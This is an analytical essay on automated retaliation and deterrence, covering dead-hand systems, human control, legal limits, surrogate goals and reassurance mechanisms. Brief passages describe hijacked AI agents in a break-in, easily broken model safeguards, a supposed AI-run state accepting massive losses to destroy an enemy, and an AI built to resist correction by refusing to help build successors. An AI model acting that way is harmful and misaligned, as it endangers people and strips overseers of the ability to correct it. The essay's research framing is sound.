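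A dead hand is easiest to justify legally as a response to a massive nuclear strike that is still under way. The attack is clearly grave enough to justify self-defence, the missiles' paths show where they came from, and hitting the attacker's remaining launchers might save lives. A dead hand is much harder to justify as a response to a disease of unknown origin or a power cut that ended last week, but AI-enabled attacks of these kinds are what make people want a more sophisticated system than Perimeter.

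### Retaliation that the rules barely reach

The promises about human control mostly concern nuclear weapons, and Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber operations. A programme like MonsterMind, if it exists, would fall outside both. The general law would still apply, so retaliating against a Russian hospital for an attack launched from China would be illegal, but no specific rule would require anyone to check the target first. States also disagree about how much damage a cyberattack must do to count as an armed attack.

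Economic penalties are the easiest to automate lawfully. A state may cut off aid, refuse visas or stop buying another country's goods, unless a treaty forbids it. Lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and a state can take them without proving that the other side did anything wrong. But seizing a foreign central bank's reserves may violate the other state's immunity, and would then need a legal justification such as the law of countermeasures.

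Governments have already tried a semi-automatic economic penalty. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Because the sanctions needed no vote to return, no single country could veto them. But people still had to decide whether to complain, Iran had a month to respond, and Russia and China rejected the result as invalid.

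Private companies have no right to take countermeasures on their own, because that right belongs to states. American computer-crime law also generally forbids a company to break into someone else's machine, even one that is attacking it, so Hugging Face couldn't lawfully have bought a system that hacked OpenAI's servers in return. The law is less clear when a company's AI attacks a foreign country and no government ordered or controlled the attack. The victim may then have no state against which it can lawfully retaliate, unless the company's government failed in some duty of its own.

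#### Recommendations that nobody refuses

The widest gap in the promises is that they allow a system that only recommends retaliation, even if people always follow its recommendation. A president with three minutes and one recommendation is still in the loop, as the Patriot crew was when it shot down the Tornado. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He warns that commanders under pressure may choose from options generated by an algorithm, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. An earlier Arms Control Association brief, *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), found that the main initiatives on military AI didn't adequately address decision-support software.

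It would also be hard to verify that a person really decides. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell from outside whether a president weighed an order carefully or approved it because a computer recommended it. Vaddi noted that each country closely guards how it builds AI into its forces.

A government could at least test its own officers. If an officer accepts all 100 of an AI's recommendations in exercises, either the AI was always right or the officer never checked. The organisers could include 20 recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the officer rejects. A rival would have little reason to trust the published score, but the government would learn whether its officers exercise the human control it has promised.

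### What researchers recommend

Most governance research on AI and nuclear weapons assumes that promises of human control need to be more specific. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from a Swedish peace research institute, notes that no governance framework specifically covers AI in nuclear systems. It suggests that governments define exactly how much human control they require and set clear red lines. An article in War on the Rocks gives a technical reason to go further: errors can spread undetected through complex systems even if a human makes the final decision.

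Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally to keeping effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement. He also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak is close to the opposite of a dead hand, since it acts automatically to prevent a launch. An enemy who could trigger the firebreak could disarm the country, but a mistaken firebreak would usually do much less harm than a mistaken strike. Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would remove much of the pressure to automate.

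*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that agreements are less promising, because they would be hard to verify, and favours limits that states impose on themselves. Self-imposed limits are probably the more realistic starting point, because a state that fears its own machine has good reason to keep a person in charge whatever its rivals do. But if the state came to believe that automatic retaliation would make it safer, nothing outside its own government would hold it to the limit. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks (2026) that they had seen "modest progress" on human control since 2024. They also thought that AI in nuclear operations was a lower priority at the Pentagon, which gives governments some time to settle the details.

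Lewis Hammond and colleagues addressed automated deterrence more directly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They treat it as one example of a general problem with commitments. AIs that can bind themselves may be able to keep bargains that people couldn't, but they can also make more credible threats, and a rigid commitment made by mistake may be impossible to undo. Their suggestions include keeping humans involved in high-stakes commitments and limiting how far AI systems can bind themselves.

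A limit that stops an AI from binding itself to retaliate might also stop it from binding itself to a peace treaty. Lawmakers could try to avoid this by allowing AIs to make irrevocable promises of restraint but not of harm. Treaties enforced by threats would still be in dispute, because a promise to punish whoever breaks the treaty fits both categories.

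## Can an attacker be deterred without automatic retaliation?

Governments already deter attacks without binding a machine to retaliate. They hide weapons that people could fire later, and they build defences that make attacks less likely to succeed. They could also automate only the mildest penalties. Researchers have proposed the less familiar options of changing what AIs threaten each other with and reassuring rivals who might attack out of fear.

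| Option | What it keeps of the deterrent | What risk it removes | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow retaliation that people order | The ability to do enormous harm after a first strike | Most retaliation for false alarms | Leaders or officers may choose not to retaliate |
| Denial | Less to gain from attacking, for any attacker | Punishing the wrong party | Attackers who can keep trying |
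| Automatic but limited penalties | Speed, and near-certainty for small attacks | Irreversible mistakes | Attacks that gain more than the penalty costs |
| Harmless substitutes for real threats | Each side's bargaining position, in theory | Most of the damage when bargaining fails | Human leaders who don't fear the substitute |
| Reassurance | No threat at all, but less reason to attack | Attacks made out of fear | Promises that rivals can't check |

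### Slow retaliation that people order

A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait until bombs have exploded, and then wait longer to find out who sent them, rather than fire as soon as its radar shows an attack. Waiting removes most of the danger from false alarms, because those of 1979, 1980 and 1995 were all discovered within minutes.

Britain says it has had at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1969. It also has a way to retaliate even if an attack kills its government. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, and each boat keeps its letter in a safe. The commander opens this "letter of last resort" only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the prime minister's options include ordering retaliation, ordering the commander not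 to retaliate, leaving the decision to the commander, and putting the boat under an ally's command. He also reported that one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

Britain's letters of last resort serve much of the same purpose as an automatic retaliation system. The prime minister writes them by hand, and each missile submarine keeps one in a safe, with orders for its commander if an attack destroys the government. An attacker can't prevent retaliation by killing the prime minister, and can't bribe anyone to change an order that is already at sea. But because nobody else reads the letter beforehand, a prime minister can promise retaliation in public and forbid it in private.

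The attacker therefore has to guess. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that a submarine survives and can fire, and a 50% chance that the letter and the commander together lead to retaliation. It then puts *p* at 45%, well above the 25% that deterrence requires in the running example. Leaders' public statements can change this guess. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said he would never use Britain's nuclear weapons. If he had become prime minister, an attacker who believed him would have put *p* much lower.

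A government can also give human commanders the authority to retaliate. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior officers to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. This made killing the president less useful to the Soviet Union, but it also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

An officer who is cut off from his government may badly misread what is happening. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain couldn't contact Moscow, and by some accounts he wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though historians dispute the details. The incident is a reason to require several officers to agree to a launch, and to delegate launch authority only after nuclear explosions at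 home, not whenever communications fail.

None of this makes a threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack more believable, so slow retaliation works best as a deterrent to a devastating attack on the homeland.

### Would the weapons survive a superintelligence?

Slow retaliation depends on weapons that survive a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a short online essay presented as quick thoughts, considers how a state with a large lead in AI might defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The leading state could destroy the weapons or their command system, intercept the missiles, or weaken the rival so gradually that its leaders never fire.

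To destroy the defender's weapons, the attacker would have to find every silo, mobile launcher, bomber and submarine and hit them all at nearly the same time. It might detect the wakes of submarines from satellites, or fill the oceans with sensors. But it might still know only roughly where each submarine was, and would need many warheads to cover the area where it could be. China, with about 600 warheads, would find this especially hard. The defender could also buy decoys and camouflage cheaply. Killing the leaders and cutting their communications would probably delay retaliation only by minutes or hours, which the attacker could use to hunt for the remaining weapons.

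Interception is expensive. According to the essay, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Deploying the interceptors would take years, giving a rival time to build more warheads or find other ways to deliver them, such as torpedoes or smuggling. An attacker could more plausibly destroy most of the weapons in a first strike and then intercept the rest, according to the essay.

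The essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but little advanced AI, so it might fall so far behind economically that it collapsed without a war. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. The essay argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to build better deterrents, which is of little use without AI. Delaney also doubts that even an early superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments can disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and he thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable an arsenal.

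These are informed guesses about technology that doesn't exist, but they help to show how much automation a country needs. A country doesn't need any if its weapons survive along with people who can fire them. Automation doesn't help if the attacker destroys or intercepts all the weapons. It helps only when weapons survive for a while but nobody can order their use in time. Orders written in advance for submarine crews already cover much of this case. An attacker able to find the submarines would probably also try to sabotage the automatic system.

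An attacker can avoid any kind of retaliation by weakening its target gradually, much as it can by salami-slicing. The essay's example is a state that uses propaganda, deniable sabotage and growing military superiority to win one concession at a time. Leaders with their own AI advisers might be harder to manipulate.

One reader of the essay suggested that a state run by AIs might accept losing 99% of its own side if it destroyed its enemy completely, because the surviving copies of the AIs could rebuild. Retaliation would barely deter such an opponent, whether a person or a machine ordered it.

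### Making attacks fail

Denial can make up for a weak threat of retaliation. In the running example, the attacker gains 5 if the attack succeeds and loses 20 if there is retaliation. If human leaders would retaliate only 10% of the time, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation is 2. A defence that cut the attack's chance of success below 40% would bring the expected gain below 2 and deter the attacker without automatic retaliation.

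Denial also works against people who have nothing to lose from retaliation. Suppose a terrorist group must spend 1 unit to mount the same attack. Even if the group doesn't fear punishment, the attack isn't worthwhile when its chance of success is below 20%. The defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is, and a defence that reacts to a false alarm usually does little harm.

Estonia's cyber policy shows how a country can limit what an attack achieves. After a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia signed an agreement in 2017 to keep copies of important government databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a data centre with legal protection similar to an embassy's. An attacker who wiped the servers in Tallinn would still cause trouble, but Estonia wouldn't lose its land register. The copies would help less if an attacker had been quietly altering the records for months before anyone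 noticed.

For biological attacks, the closest equivalent is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021. It aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first fully tested covid vaccine was approved nearly eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Faster vaccines would save lives whether a disease came from a laboratory or an animal, but they would do less to deter a group satisfied with the deaths it could cause in the first 100 days.

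Generous and colleagues also discuss rapid countermeasures, stronger efforts to stop weapons from spreading, and safeguards to keep AI models from helping to build weapons. They are unsure how well any of this will work. Governments have rarely wanted to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. Safeguards on AI models are easy to break, and no country controls the models that others release.

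Some defences make war more likely. A shield that can't stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the few missiles a rival has left after a first strike, so the rival could see the shield as preparation for one. Vaccines and backup databases don't have this problem, because they don't make it easier to attack anyone.

### Automating only what people can undo

A government could automate mild penalties and have people decide on any lethal response. Banks already do something similar when they block a suspicious card payment and then ask the customer about it. After an AI-enabled attack, a system might suspend the suspected accounts' access to cloud computing, or hold certain financial transfers for three days. Either penalty would expire unless officials renewed it.

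Some of these measures work even if nobody knows who is guilty. In the Hugging Face break-in, automatically suspending the cloud application that the agents had hijacked could have interrupted the attack, and the application's innocent owner could have had it back the next day.

Limited penalties can't deter a large attack by themselves, but they can be useful alongside other measures. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 5. It faces a 90% chance of an automatic penalty, with a loss of 2, and a 10% chance that people still order full retaliation, with a loss of 20. Its expected loss is 1.8 + 2 = 3.8, which isn't enough to deter the attack. If a defence also halves the chance of success, the expected gain falls to 2.5 and the attacker is deterred. Without the automatic penalty, the expected loss would be only 2, and the attacker would still expect a net gain of 0.5.

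"Reversible" can be misleading, though, because patients may die if a hospital loses its computers for three days, and a company that can't pay its staff may not recover. A safer design would exempt essential services and limit the total damage the system could do before a person reviewed its actions. It would also only withdraw the defender's own services, without breaking into other people's machines, so it wouldn't affect attackers who don't use those services.

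Designers would have to decide who could cancel the penalty. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty for misusing powerful AI should include an override like the Security Council's in the Iran snapback. A very powerful state might use the override to escape punishment, but without one, a false accusation could be disastrous.

### Threatening something harmless

Suppose Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that Alice could make herself care intensely about something meaningless, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob could then threaten to make the sphere. Alice might still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her.

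Baumann calls the added aim a surrogate goal. Designers might be able to change what an AI cares about, which people can't easily do for themselves. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, a year before Baumann's post.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a more general version. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how representatives bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the representatives would otherwise have bargained.

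In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, which could be an AI, to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. If both countries send armies to demand it, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. In the table, the first number in each pair is for country A and the second for country B.

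| Decision | Real result with armies | Value in the AIs' new instructions | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A yields, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The AIs face the same numbers under the new instructions as they did with armies, so they should bargain the same way. The only difference is that a clash no longer hurts anyone. If each AI made a demand a quarter of the time, independently, they would clash one time in 16, and each country's average result would rise from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know how often their AIs would clash, because none of the four outcomes is worse than before.

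This could take much of the danger out of a commitment race. If the AIs' commitments collided, the real damage would be smaller, but the AIs would still treat the collision as a disaster, so in theory they would be no more willing to risk it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another version, in which AIs that fail to agree simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one.

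#### When it fails

The idea depends on several conditions, and a retaliation system might break any of them.

- **Neither side can cheat.** If A secretly keeps its army and B doesn't, A gets 5 and B gets −5. Each country's instructions must therefore be visible and binding, and must apply only if the other country gives matching ones.
- **The threatener believes in the surrogate goal.** Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that people judge what others care about partly from how they behave. Alice avoids danger every day, but ideally she would spend nothing on preventing platinum spheres, so Bob has little evidence that she cares about them.
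- **The harmless threat is at least as attractive as the real one.** Bob may privately know that a killing would cost him less than a platinum sphere. Alice could make the sphere a more tempting target, but that would also make it easier to extort money from her.
- **Neither side demands more because a clash has become cheaper.** The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A country might give its AI more aggressive instructions once it knew that no war would follow.
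- **Both sides accept the same version.** They might each insist on a different safe improvement, and so end up with a new bargaining problem.
- **Nobody has already made an incompatible commitment.** Developers might, for example, strictly forbid an AI to change its values, and so rule out a surrogate goal by accident.

A more basic difficulty for deterrence is that human leaders won't fear a penalty that only their AI dislikes. If B's leaders decide whether to attack, a threat to make platinum spheres will not stop them. The substitute threat works only if they have handed that decision to an AI and can't take it back. Surrogate goals may therefore be useful between two AIs that already have that irrevocable power, but they are a poor reason to grant it.

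Even when a surrogate goal works, Alice may still lose her money to extortion. Baumann's idea protects her only from the worst result of a threat.

#### Early tests and extensions

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. In each of 101 scenarios, someone threatened either to harm the model's user or to burn an equally large amount of money. A typical threat against the user was to spend $100 on advertisements attacking their business. The model was meant to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

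Simply telling the model to care about burned money worked badly. Further training on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first decided whether the threat was a surrogate, then translated it into the equivalent real threat, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 separate scenarios without threats, it changed the model's decisions about preventing money from burning by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

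The tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the only choices were to give in or refuse. In a real conflict, a missile threat might draw in a neighbouring country, while a harmless substitute would not. A threatened government might also evacuate a city or strengthen its defences, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to a threat of burning money would be.

Some games allow no safe improvement unless the players have other ways to commit themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) that letting players promise each other payments made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. In their version of chicken, a crash gives each player a payoff of −9. Under the agreement, two players who both refuse to swerve enter a lottery that gives each an average payoff of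 −2. They would still crash 5 times in 12, instead of every time.

Rival governments would find it hard to accept binding instructions that both sides can read. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check only afterwards, including promises to disarm by giving up certain actions. Such promises might suit governments that can't inspect each other's AIs, but they offer little protection against a first strike, since the victim would discover the broken promise only after the attack.

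### Reassuring a frightened rival

Reassurance is meant for rivals who might attack out of fear. Spending money on a peaceful gesture wouldn't prove much, because an aggressive government would also pay for one if it prevented an attack before its AI was ready. Patell and Guest therefore look at ways to stop the United States from breaking a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, or to punish it if it did.

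#### Escrow

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would give valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise not to attack. But if it got the assets back on a fixed date, it could attack after that. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips permanently in another country. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

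The deposit would have to be very large. If dominating its rivals were worth 50 to an aggressive government, and the host had an 80% chance of destroying the deposit in time, the deposit would have to be worth more than 62.5 to deter that government. Powerful AI might also make a country so rich that it no longer cared about the loss, or so strong that it could take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

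#### Active shields

An active shield is a weapon that its owner physically can't use until someone else attacks. This would prevent its use in a first strike, but people could still decide whether to fire it in self-defence. It could therefore work well alongside slow, human-controlled retaliation.

Rivals would have to confirm that the lock was real and covered most of the arsenal. The lock would also need to recognise an attack, which brings back many of the problems of automatic retaliation. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, or an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating the unlocking rules, each side would have a reason to propose rules it secretly knew how to cheat.

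A geographical limit is simpler. A missile that disables itself over a particular country needs to detect only its own location, without having to establish who started the war. But it would be useless for retaliating against that country, so the owner would lose some of its deterrent.

#### Automatic degradation

Automatic degradation is similar to a dead hand, but it targets its owner's assets. If credible evidence showed that the United States had launched a first strike, the system would lock or destroy some of the country's own important assets. It might, for example, cut the power to military data centres. Designers could limit the damage by making the lock expire after a set time.

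A false alarm would not kill anyone abroad, but it could leave the United States exposed, so an enemy would have a reason to forge evidence of an American attack. Patell and Guest note that forging a signal may be harder than blocking one if the system accepts only authenticated messages. But with physical sensors such as radar, creating a false signal may be easier than hiding every real one.

#### Doubts about reassurance

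Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they don't think it obviously should. If rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it against them, even several mechanisms together might not reassure them without technical breakthroughs. Rivals who were less certain would be easier to reassure. They might also expect to catch up, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

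A government could also get around any of these limits by building a new AI without them. In principle, it could design its current AI to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. But Patell and Guest warn that this would mean deliberately making the AI harder to correct. Someone with worse intentions could use the same method to make harmful goals permanent.
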